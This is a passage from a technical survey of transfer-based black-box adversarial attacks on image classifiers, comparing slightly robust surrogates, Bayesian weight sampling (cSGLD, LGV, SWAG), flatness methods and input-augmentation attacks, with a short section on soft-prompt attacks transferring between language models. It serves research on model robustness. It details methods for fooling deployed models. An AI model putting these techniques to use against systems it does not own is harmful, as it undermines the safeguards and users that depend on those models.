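Some targets resist one kind of perturbation but not another. Random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, were easy to fool in the digit test. One tree chose between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross a similar threshold in every tree. The forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect all the trees.

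### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training is a defence, but a small amount of it also makes a network a better surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their training budget, the Euclidean length of the perturbations they were trained to resist. The researchers assigned a random wrong label to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran a strengthened version of I-FGSM for 300 steps at ε = 16/255. The table gives the percentage of examples that each target classified as the assigned wrong label.

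| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| MobileNet v2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |

Attack success rose sharply when the surrogate had a little adversarial training and fell again with more. Of these four targets, ResNet-50 v2 was the hardest for the ordinary surrogate to attack, even though the two models are closely related. The best training budget depends on the target. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the success rate was 26.7% with a budget of 1 and 11.2% with a budget of 0.1.

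Springer and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the features that networks use, where a feature is any pattern in the image to which a network's last internal layer responds. They propose that ordinary networks each rely on many features that other networks don't use, while a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of all the other networks. With too much adversarial training, the surrogate stops using the fragile features that ordinary targets still depend on, so the attack doesn't alter those features.

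To test this, they perturbed one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it and to a second image in nearly the same way. They then checked whether the target's internal responses to the two images had also become similar. With an ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity between VGG-16's two responses was 0.33. It rose to 0.53 with a surrogate trained at a budget of 0.1 and fell back to 0.33 at a budget of 5. The attack's success rose and fell in the same way.

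These cosines can only be compared within one target model. With the ordinary surrogate, CLIP had a cosine of 0.53 and predicted the attacker's chosen label 0.4% of the time, while EfficientNet-B4 had a cosine of 0.09 and did so 39.6% of the time. Feature overlap, at least when measured this way, doesn't predict which targets an attacker will fool.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found a similar rise and fall for smaller image datasets but explains it differently. As the training budget grew, the surrogate kept getting smoother, but its gradients aligned less and less with the target's. At small budgets the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment, and at large budgets the reverse is true. The smoothest surrogates in this experiment were not the best, which qualifies the advice from Demontis and colleagues to prefer simple, smooth surrogates.

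The two explanations seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues found that a little adversarial training makes the surrogate's features more like the target's, while *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that it makes the two models' gradients less alike. But Springer and colleagues compared features after a 300-step attack, and the other paper compared gradients at the original image. A smoother surrogate's gradient changes less during the attack, so the attack could start in a slightly worse direction and still reach an image that transfers better. If so, the feature measurement already includes some of the benefit of smoothness.

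*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* proposes that gradient alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data that the surrogate learns from. The perturbed training images no longer look like natural ones, so the surrogate learns a slightly different task from the target's. The researchers tested this by altering the training data in four other ways. They blended pairs of images, pasted a patch of one image onto another, blanked out patches, or softened the labels so that the correct one was no longer treated as certain. All four methods reduced alignment, generally more at higher strength, and made transfer worse. The alterations that gave the surrogate its best accuracy on new images gave the worst transfer, so an attacker can't choose a surrogate by its accuracy.

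Penalising large input gradients made surrogates smoother without altering the data, but these surrogates didn't always beat ones trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. SAM gave less smoothness but better alignment than the gradient penalty. Combining the two produced better surrogates than existing methods.

### The dispute over features

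The feature explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that are highly predictive of the label but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt. People can't make sense of them, but they are useful to a network trained only for accuracy. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that disrupts a shared pattern fools both.

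The account can also be tested without attacking a second network. If a perturbation towards "cat" contains real information about cats, a network should be able to learn from such perturbations and use what it learned on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment, summarises evidence that networks found highly predictive features in adversarial examples and that these features generalised well to new real-world data. They would not have generalised if adversarial perturbations only exploited quirks of one trained network.

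Nakkiran replied in *Distill* in 2019 with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. In this debate, a bug is a flaw in one trained network that corresponds to nothing in the data. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network and do not transfer to others. If such examples exist, shared predictive features can't be the cause of every adversarial example.

The two results are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues give evidence that some perturbations carry predictive information, and Nakkiran shows that an attacker can find perturbations that affect only one network. They conflict only if one reads the original claim as covering all adversarial examples, and the "too" in Nakkiran's title suggests that he accepts both kinds. How common each kind is among the examples that an ordinary attack produces remains an open question. That proportion matters most to a black-box attacker,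 because I-FGSM makes any change that increases the surrogate's loss, whether or not it involves features that other models share.

An adversarial example that fails to transfer may still exploit a real feature of the data rather than a bug. The two centre pixels that Tramèr and colleagues altered in each digit were such a feature, yet an attack on them didn't transfer to a linear model. Telling the two cases apart requires training a new network on the perturbations. A suitable network could learn the task from the two pixels but would learn nothing from a true bug.

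Springer and colleagues agree that features explain transfer, but they conclude that ordinary networks don't necessarily share many features, even when their architectures are similar. They suspect that successful transfer between ordinary networks depends on a few very fragile features that both networks happen to use. This would explain why untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones. Disrupting a few shared features may be enough to stop a model from predicting the right label, but it probably isn't enough to make the model choose one particular wrong label.

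### Attacks on a network's internal representations

Two networks can also process the same features differently. To find out whether this affects transfer, Gupta and colleagues compared perturbations of the image with perturbations of the network's representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Suppose a network represents a photograph with two numbers, the first for stripes and the second for wheels. A second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, and its final layer accounts for the swap. Adding stripes to the photograph affects both networks equally, but adding 1 to the first number inside each network means more stripes in one and more wheels in the other.

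The proof covers this swap as well as the rotations in the theory section. Let the first network compute $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation and $w$ holds the final layer's weights. The second network has $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde{w} = Q^\top w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. Since $\tilde{w}^\top\tilde{\phi}(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$, an attack on the image transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by $w^\top\delta$ and the second's by

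$$\tilde{w}^\top\delta = w^\top Q\,\delta$$

These are equal for every δ only if $Q^\top w = w$, meaning the transformation leaves the final layer's weights unchanged. When $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. Strong transfer is extremely rare in large representations. For a representation of $H$ numbers, the probability that the share of the effect that carries over exceeds $t$ in either direction is at most $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$. With 512 numbers, the probability that this share reaches 0.2 in either direction is at most about 1 in 14,000.

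Real networks don't differ by a simple rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They used the ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the surrogate networks assign all of them to another chosen class. They applied it to the images or to the representation at one of four layers. The image perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. The representation perturbations fooled the surrogates but largely failed on the other networks. Those at the earliest layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Larger perturbations had a stronger effect on the surrogates but didn't improve transfer.

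The perturbation budgets in this experiment ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget allows changes of about 64 brightness steps, eight times the usual 8/255. A perturbation that large could contain recognisable parts of the chosen class, so the success of the image attacks is weak evidence about small perturbations. The representation attacks' failure is more informative because it occurred even with large perturbations.

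The researchers then used language models to test whether matching representations would restore transfer. They attacked with soft prompts, which are learned vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose internal responses to the same text had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model, produced by further training on three datasets, where the average similarity was above 0.9. Because those versions also share a starting point and probably behave alike in many other ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representations.

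Gupta and colleagues also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of two models' responses to many inputs. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1. Even a score this high doesn't guarantee that a representation attack will transfer, because a rotation leaves the score unchanged but, as the proof shows, is enough to defeat the attack. The attack can transfer only if the two models store the same information in the same directions.

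The other attacks in this literature perturb the image, so mismatched representations alone can't explain why they fail to transfer. When they do fail, the networks must respond differently to the image itself.

### What researchers changed and what they only measured

The best-supported findings concern settings that the researchers controlled: the size of the perturbation, the attacker's goal, the strength of the penalty on complexity, the amount of adversarial training and the layer under attack. Because the researchers varied these settings themselves, they can attribute the resulting changes in transfer to them, at least for the networks they tested. Springer and colleagues, for instance, used only ResNet-50 surrogates, so they can't say whether the same training budget would suit another architecture.

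The evidence for the explanations of these effects is weaker. Demontis and colleagues measured loss variability and gradient alignment and found that both track transfer, but they didn't change either one separately. Springer and colleagues varied robustness and found that feature overlap rose and fell with it. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* came closer to a direct test by using training methods that favour either smoothness or alignment and then combining them, although each method affects both to some extent. Calculus independently supports the gradient alignment explanation, but only for steps small enough that the gradients hardly change.

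The evidence for the feature account is mixed. Networks can learn from adversarial perturbations, which shows that the perturbations contain predictive information, and Nakkiran's construction shows that some adversarial examples don't need shared features. Neither result establishes that shared features cause any particular example to transfer. For representation attacks, the proof establishes the exact effect of a rotation, but the evidence that alignment restores transfer in trained models is a correlation between models that also differ in other ways.

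A more decisive experiment would train several surrogates that are equally accurate and smooth but whose gradients align to different degrees with those of one fixed target. This requires the target's gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks but a researcher with access to both networks can compute.

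## Attack trials with a distribution over the surrogate's weights

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, assume a black-box attacker who can't query the target or see its weights but knows its architecture, its training data and the penalty on large weights. The attacker doesn't know the results of the random steps in training. Training starts from random weights, and the standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updates them on one random batch of images at a time. To the attacker, the target is one draw from all the networks that this process could have produced.

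Gubri and colleagues argue that the distribution of these networks is approximately the Bayesian posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$. They cite evidence that SGD tends to find a given solution about as often as the posterior would predict, and they concede that nobody has proved this in general. If it holds, the best perturbation is the one that minimises the average probability of the correct label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \int p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta_i)$$

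Nobody can compute the integral for a network with millions of weights, so the right-hand side uses Monte Carlo sampling to replace it with an average over $M$ sets of weights drawn from the posterior. I-FGSM needs almost no change, because the attacker just computes the gradient on one of the sampled networks at each step and then moves on to another. Attacking 15 networks takes no more computation per step than attacking one.

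In practice, attackers increase the average loss instead of reducing the average probability of the correct label. The two are not equivalent, although Li and colleagues write them as if they were, because one badly fooled network can dominate the average loss, as it can with squared error. Suppose one perturbation lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.3 on both of two networks, while another lowers it to 0.0001 on one network and leaves it at 0.9 on the other. The first perturbation gives the lower average probability (0.30 against 0.45), but the second gives the higher average loss (4.66 against 1.20).

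### Sampling weights in cycles

Gubri and colleagues draw from the posterior with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It moves through the possible weights and ideally spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Each cycle begins with a high learning rate, so the updates are large enough to carry the network away from the last solution. The learning rate then falls, and the algorithm adds random noise to the updates and saves the weights at intervals. On ImageNet, each cycle lasted 45 epochs (passes through the training data) and yielded three networks.

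If the target is a random draw, the ideal surrogates are networks trained independently in the same way, because they come from the same distribution. Gubri and colleagues therefore counted how many such networks it took to match cSGLD. For I-FGSM with a per-pixel budget on ImageNet, it took 4.3 ResNet-50s, which needed 2.5 times as much computation to train as the cSGLD run. That run lasted 225 epochs, enough for 15 networks at three per cycle. Those 15 were only slightly more effective than four independent networks, because networks from a single run resemble one another.

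cSGLD usually beat even 15 independent networks on the smaller datasets under a Euclidean budget. But Gubri and colleagues found that the gradients of the ordinary networks often vanished in these tests, which leaves I-FGSM with no direction to step in. cSGLD's advantage here is probably due more to that failure than to the quality of the posterior.

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can put a prior on that too. In principle, Bayes' rule then weights each candidate architecture by how well it accounts for the training data, but Gubri and colleagues gave all the candidates equal weight. They used four architectures as surrogates and a fifth as the target. I-FGSM fooled the five ImageNet targets 66% of the time on average with one ordinary network per architecture, and 90% of the time with cSGLD samples of each architecture.

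Using cSGLD on a ResNet-50 alone raised the average success rate on four targets of other designs from 23% to 52%. Four ordinary networks of different designs reached 65% on the same targets, so varying the architecture helped more than varying the weights of one architecture, but it also took four times as much training and four gradients per step.

Gubri and colleagues compared cSGLD with other ways to collect networks. Fast geometric ensembling, which stays near one solution, overtook cSGLD on CIFAR-10 once it had enough training. On ImageNet it did worse than methods that visit several solutions, including snapshot ensembling, which restarts training in cycles as cSGLD does but doesn't try to sample from a posterior. Visiting several solutions may therefore matter more on ImageNet than visiting them in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

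### LGV: weights from a high-learning-rate path

The same group later dropped the cycles. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) take an ordinary trained ResNet-50 and train it for another five to ten epochs at a constant, high learning rate, half the initial rate of its original training. They save the weights four times per epoch and attack the saved networks in turn. The high rate pushes the network out of its original solution and across a wide area around it, hence the name, which stands for "large geometric vicinity".

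They explain the method by the shape of the loss, but it can also be given a Bayesian interpretation. According to a result they cite in their earlier paper, SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a distribution that approximates the posterior around one solution.

They also attacked several simpler surrogates to find out which part of the method matters. The table shows each surrogate's average success rate over eight ImageNet targets, one of which was another ResNet-50.

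| Surrogate | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.1 |
| The same network with random noise on its weights | 31.4 |
| One network with the average of the LGV weights | 50.3 |
| The averaged network with random noise on its weights | 55.8 |
| All the LGV networks in turn | 70.9 |

Adding random noise to the weights helped even without further training, but only within a narrow range of noise levels. Adding noise directly to the input gradients did not help, so the improvement depends on how changes in the weights alter the gradient rather than on randomness alone.

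More than half of LGV's total gain came from the averaged network, which is a single surrogate with no distribution over its weights. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the loss around the averaged weights. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue, which gives the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, was 558 for the original network and 30 for the averaged one. When they moved the weights a distance of 100 in a random direction, the loss rose by 6.67 for the original network and 0.40 for the averaged one.

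The proposed link between flatness in the weights and attacks on the image is that the surrogate's and target's losses, viewed as functions of the image, are roughly shifted copies of each other. If the attack finds a narrow peak on the surrogate, the same image may miss the corresponding peak on the target. If the peak is broad, the image is more likely to stay on it despite the shift. In plots averaged over 500 images, the LGV networks had broader peaks than the original network, and the loss of a ResNet-50 target had a similar shape but was slightly shifted.

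Flatness doesn't fully explain how well adversarial examples transfer. The individual LGV networks were also flatter than the original, yet examples made on them transferred less well than those made on the network with their averaged weights. Attacking all the LGV networks in turn raised the success rate 21 points above that of the averaged network, whereas adding random noise to the averaged weights raised it by 5.5. The directions in which the weights moved during the extra training must therefore help examples transfer.

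These directions were partly interchangeable between networks. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50, measured how each saved network's weights deviated from that run's average, and added those deviations to the first run's average. The resulting networks beat random noise by 8.6 points on average but fell 7.5 points short of those built with the first network's own deviations.

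### Gaussian weights, fine-tuning and SWAG

Li and colleagues built their distribution in stages and reported the attack's success at each stage. On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and tested I-FGSM at ε = 4/255 on six target models with other architectures.

| Surrogate | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 43.06 |
| Gaussian noise on the weights | 57.36 |
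| Gaussian noise after fine-tuning | 78.98 |
| Gaussian noise after fine-tuning, with SWAG | 83.38 |

For the second row, they leave the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as they are and assume that the posterior is an isotropic Gaussian around them:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \sigma^2 I)$$

"Isotropic" means that every weight varies independently and by the same typical amount, σ. Li and colleagues choose this form because they don't know how real targets are distributed and so have no reason to favour any direction. At each step of I-FGSM, the attacker draws fresh noise, adds it to the weights and computes the gradient. This gives the attacker an unlimited supply of surrogates, whereas cSGLD and LGV produce a fixed set.

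A network with noisy weights tends to be a worse classifier. Fine-tuning, which here means ten more epochs of training, moves $\hat\theta$ to a place where the noisy networks also do well. The natural objective is the average training loss over the noise:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\hat\theta + \Delta)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss averaged over the training set. Estimating this well requires many draws of noise for every update, so Li and colleagues replace the average with the worst case in a region around $\hat\theta$:

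$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \max_{\Delta}\; L(\hat\theta + \Delta)$$

If the loss is approximately linear within the region, the worst change follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $g = \nabla L(\hat\theta)$. This gives $\Delta^* = \lambda g / \|g\|$, where λ is the radius of the region. To update the weights, they need the gradient at $\hat\theta + \Delta^*$, and they estimate it from a shorter step of size $\gamma\Delta^*$:

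$$g + \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\nabla L(\hat\theta + \gamma\Delta^*) - g\Big)$$

This is very close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes a step of length ρ along $g/\|g\|$ and uses the gradient at that point. If γ = 1, the two terms in $g$ cancel and the formula reduces to SAM with ρ = λ. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 and γ = 0.1 on ImageNet, so they measured the change in the gradient over a distance of 0.1 and extrapolated it to 1.

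The averaged objective also favours flat solutions, even before the switch to the worst case. To second order,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta + \Delta)\big] \approx L(\hat\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace of the Hessian, adds up the curvature in every direction. Asking for weights that work well under Gaussian noise is therefore approximately the same as asking for a low loss and little total curvature.

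The radius λ is only loosely connected to the Gaussian. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with σ = 0.009, the value used in the attack after fine-tuning, a sampled network typically lies at a distance of about 30 from $\hat\theta$. The radius in that experiment was 2, so practically none of the samples fall within it. Fine-tuning still helped, raising the lowest clean test accuracy among 100 networks sampled at this σ from 90.59% to 91.91%.

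SWAG, the last stage, estimates the Gaussian from the path that the weights take during fine-tuning. The average of the weights along the path becomes the mean, and their spread becomes the covariance, so a weight that moved a lot during training also varies a lot between samples. Li and colleagues add the isotropic noise on top:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}},\; \Sigma_{\mathrm{SWAG}} + \sigma^2 I)$$

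Full SWAG also estimates how weights vary together. Li and colleagues found that leaving this out made little difference to the attack, so they kept only a separate variance for each weight. SWAG also moves the centre of the distribution to an average of many networks. LGV's averaged network transferred well without a distribution, so SWAG's extra 4.4 points may come more from the new centre than from the better-fitted spread.

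### ImageNet and the comparison with an ensemble

This complete method raised the ImageNet average from 27.69% to 91.33% at ε = 8/255. Its lowest rate was 73.12%, on Inception v3. LGV averaged 72.28% on the same ten targets.

The stages contributed in roughly the same way as on CIFAR-10. For five of the targets (VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception v3, DenseNet and MobileNet), the average success rate was 31% with plain I-FGSM, 56% with Gaussian noise, 83% after fine-tuning and 93% with SWAG. SWAG helped most against Inception v3, where it raised the success rate from 51% to 73%.

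LGV also trains the surrogate for several more epochs, so the 19-point difference between the two methods does not come from extra training alone. Some of it may come from how many networks each attack uses per step. LGV normally uses one, and Li and colleagues note in a later paper that it does better with five.

An attacker can do without Bayesian methods by downloading several networks and attacking them together, as Liu and colleagues did. Li and colleagues tested an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. On the seven remaining targets, the ensemble's average success rate was 46.58%, compared with 92.21% for their method using only a ResNet-50. (Their text compares the ensemble's figure with 91.33%, which is their method's average over all ten targets.) Combining the four networks in a way that reduces the disagreement between their gradients raised the ensemble's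 average to 57.52%.

The ensemble improved on a single ResNet-50, which averaged 27% on those seven targets with plain I-FGSM. But the ensemble's members were ordinary trained networks, while the Bayesian surrogate had been fine-tuned for flatness for ten epochs. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of using many variants of one network instead of four architectures from the effect of fine-tuning. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments, where the sampled networks were not fine-tuned for flatness, four ordinary architectures did better than many samples of one architecture.

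When Li and colleagues added MobileNet to their own method, the method's average rose by less than a percentage point, to 93.11%. The average was already above 92%, which left little room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't show that a second architecture is useless.

### Adding a distribution over the input

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) extend the method by adding Gaussian noise to the image as well as the weights. They reason that networks preprocess images differently, so the target may not receive exactly the input the attacker optimised. At each step, the attack averages the loss over five sampled networks and five noisy copies of the image. Fine-tuning now also guards against the worst small change to each training image.

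The average improvement of 19.14% on ImageNet claimed in the abstract is a difference in percentage points, from 56.06% for the earlier method to 75.20% for the new one, at ε = 8/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The earlier method scored higher in the first paper, 91.33% at the same budget, because the ten targets were different. Only four of the new targets were convolutional networks of the kind tested before, and the other six included four vision transformers. The average on those four convolutional networks rose from 94% to 98%, so nearly all the improvement came from the other six targets. On CIFAR-10, where the targets and ε (4/255) were the same as before, the gain was 2.08 points.

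In an ablation, the researchers switched the parts of the fine-tuning objective on and off and measured the average success rate on the ten ImageNet targets.

| Fine-tuning guards against | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of change | 47.66 |
| Changes to the weights (λ = 1) | 55.58 |
| Changes to the image | 74.33 |
| Both | 75.20 |

The worst-case term for the weights added almost 8 points by itself but less than 1 point when the term for the image was already included. The two terms may have largely the same effect, since both make the surrogate's loss smoother. The term for the image does this directly in input space, where the attack takes place. Li and colleagues point out that this term resembles adversarial training, so it may also help for the same reason that Springer and colleagues' slightly robust surrogates did.

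Plain I-FGSM scored 20.47% on the same targets, 27 points below the first row. Further training, SWAG and the noise in the attack therefore accounted for much of the improvement, even without a worst-case term. Li and colleagues re-tuned the remaining settings for every combination, so the rows differ in more than the objective.

### Is the distribution a posterior?

The prior and the data determine how wide a posterior is. In the coin example, the prior and the data fixed the probability of a fair coin at 0.61, whether or not that answer was useful. Li and colleagues instead tried a range of widths for the isotropic Gaussian and recorded how often the attack fooled the CIFAR-10 targets. The best width, σ = 0.012, gave the 57.36% result. SWAG estimates its spread from training, but Li and colleagues rescale it by a constant factor, 1.5 on ImageNet.

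Tuning for transfer is a sensible way to design an attack, but it makes the Gaussian a setting of the attack rather than an inference about the target. It also assumes some access to targets. In the later paper, Li and colleagues tuned on 500 images that were not in the test set. This guards against fitting the settings to particular images, but they could still be fitted to the networks under attack. An attacker with no access to the target would have to tune on other networks and hope that the settings carry over too.

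Li and colleagues exclude the surrogate's own architecture from every average, so none of the targets they average over could be a draw from their Gaussian. No setting of a ResNet-50's weights, for example, produces a VGG-19. They suggest that SWAG helps because its Gaussian aligns better with the distribution of the targets' weights, but that can't be literally true for these targets. At most, the sampled networks' predictions might differ from one another in the same ways that they differ from the target's.

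*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* raises the same problem for the theory. It treats surrogates and targets as coming from two separate distributions, because a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on the same images differ in both architecture and training strategy. More samples from the surrogate distribution improve the attacker's estimate of the average loss over it, but they don't bring that distribution closer to the target distribution.

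Gubri and colleagues' argument for a Bayesian surrogate depends on the same condition. They reason that Bayesian averaging is the natural choice when the target lies within the set of models that the prior covers, and that an ensemble may be better when it doesn't. In their tests, cSGLD also improved transfer to held-out architectures, which don't meet this condition, so their assumptions don't explain that improvement.

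Li and colleagues' Gaussian, which covers the surroundings of one solution, beat cSGLD, which visits several solutions and so samples the posterior more faithfully. Their average success rates at ε = 4/255 on five ImageNet targets were 80% and 58%, respectively. The comparison isn't clean, because Li and colleagues copied the cSGLD results from the earlier paper and fine-tuned their own surrogate for flatness. Still, it suggests that most of the difference comes from something other than how faithfully each method samples the posterior.

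Some of the LGV results fit the Bayesian account better. Gubri and colleagues broke the spread of the LGV weights into directions and measured how much each one contributed to transfer. When the target was another ResNet-50, a direction's contribution was almost proportional to how much the weights varied along it. We would expect this if the variation between LGV networks resembles the variation between independently trained ResNet-50s. When the target was Inception v3, every direction contributed about equally. The variation in a ResNet-50's weights was apparently informative about another ResNet-50, but much less so about a different architecture.

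A direct test would be to choose the Gaussian's width without running any attacks, for instance by how well the averaged predictions fit new images, and then check whether transfer peaks at the same width. If it peaked at a different width, the distribution would be useful for a reason other than its accuracy as a posterior.

### Flatness without a distribution

SAM produces a single flat network and no distribution, so researchers can use it to test flatness separately. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, began with the known trick of stopping a surrogate's training early to improve transfer. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets was best between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut, when the sharpness of the loss suddenly dropped. As training continued, sharpness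 gradually rose again and transfer declined.

Gubri and colleagues found evidence against the usual explanation for why early stopping improves transfer, which is that networks learn robust features first and fragile, non-robust ones later. They trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, transfer from the second surrogate should have kept improving as it learned more non-robust features. Instead, both surrogates transferred best at about the same stage of training, then got worse.

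They then trained surrogates with SAM over an unusually large radius. These beat early-stopped surrogates by up to 28.8 percentage points. Ordinary training gave similar accuracy on clean images, so better classification doesn't explain why the SAM surrogates transferred better. A single flat network can therefore provide much of the benefit that Li and colleagues get from fine-tuning. Since their fine-tuning objective is almost the same as SAM's, this part of the gain doesn't need a Bayesian explanation.

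Averaging over several networks helps separately from flattening the surrogate. LGV did better when it started from a SAM-trained network, and Gubri and colleagues conclude that the two methods improve different things, with SAM giving one network a more generic representation of the image and LGV supplying several different networks. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trials, Gaussian noise raised the success rate by 14 points before any fine-tuning had flattened the surrogate. That gain requires a distribution over the weights, but the distribution used had the same spread for every weight, and only its centre came from the training data.

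## Attack trials with a prior on the image or the perturbation

Sampling the surrogate's weights gives an attacker many networks, but the strongest versions of this method need several epochs of further training. An attacker can avoid that training by keeping the surrogate fixed and changing the image at each step, as attackers did before anyone described the approach as Bayesian.

### Random changes to the image

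With input augmentation, the attacker computes each I-FGSM gradient on one or more altered copies of the current image, so a perturbation that works only when every pixel is exactly in place gains little. Four well-known attacks differ mainly in the alteration:

- Diverse inputs (DI) resizes the image and pads the edges.
- The scale-invariant method (SIM) multiplies all the pixel values by several different factors.
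- Admix blends in a small fraction of a picture from another category.
- Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

All four look for the perturbation that most increases an average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\pi}\big[J(\theta_S,\, T(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $T$ is an alteration drawn from the distribution π. Giving the surrogate an altered image produces the same output as giving the original image to a classifier that applies $T$ and then runs the surrogate. A distribution over alterations is therefore also a distribution over classifiers, all with the same weights. The implicit prior is that the target responds to the image roughly as one of these classifiers does.

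Fan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *MaskBlock*, gave this practice a Bayesian derivation. They swap the usual roles, so that the image takes the place of the network's weights and the surrogate takes the place of the training data. On this reading, I-FGSM is maximum likelihood with a single data point, which explains why it overfits. The Bayesian alternative averages over images $x'$ drawn from a posterior:

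$$\min_{\delta}\; \int p(y \mid x'+\delta)\; p(x' \mid \theta_S)\, dx'$$

Nobody can compute this posterior, so Fan and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution $q$. Normally one would fit $q$ to the posterior, with a penalty for differing from the prior, but they assume that $q$ and the prior are both uniform over images close to $x$. This removes the penalty and leaves nothing to fit. The images come from the same distribution whichever surrogate the attacker has, so the method never updates on data. In the coin example, this would mean betting on the next toss knowing only what is in the bag.

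The attack blanks out one 56-by-56-pixel square in each copy of the image. Fan and colleagues point out that DI, SIM and Admix fit the same formula with different alterations, but any alteration that keeps the image recognisable and the surrogate's loss low also fits it. The derivation gives no reason to expect one of them to transfer better than another.

In a trial on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/255, MaskBlock beat I-FGSM by an average of 15.7 percentage points over 12 pairs of networks. The momentum method (MI), which steps along a running total of past gradients and doesn't otherwise alter the image, beat MaskBlock on 11 of the 12 pairs. When Fan and colleagues added MaskBlock to a hybrid of several existing attacks, the success rate rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points.

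Li and colleagues' later attack, which adds Gaussian noise to both the weights and the image, is a clearer example of a distribution over the input. Before any fine-tuning, adding noise to both raised the average success rate on ten ImageNet targets by 17 points over adding it to the weights alone. They fixed the spread of the noise in advance for that comparison, but they also used SWAG to estimate a distribution for the input from data.

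### BayAtk

Fan and colleagues posted the MaskBlock paper in August 2022 and revised it in January 2025. The revised version, *Transferable Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Approach* (2025), appeared at the security conference AsiaCCS and adds a new derivation and a stronger attack, BayAtk.

The new derivation starts from the joint probability of the attacked image and its correct label, which the attacker wants to make small:

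$$\min_{\delta}\; p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta_S)\; p(x+\delta \mid \theta_S)$$

The first factor is the surrogate's probability for the correct label. Fan and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks set the second factor to 1 and so solve a maximum likelihood problem. They propose replacing the 1 with a prior chosen so that the example transfers.

To decide what makes a good prior, Fan and colleagues divide the features a network uses into cross-model features, which many networks learn, and model-specific features, which matter to only one. An attack can succeed against the surrogate by disrupting its model-specific features, which barely affects the target. The first weight in the three-weight example is a model-specific feature. In one photograph they use as an example, ResNet-50 is sensitive to a region in the upper left, DenseNet-121 to one in the lower right, and both to the centre.

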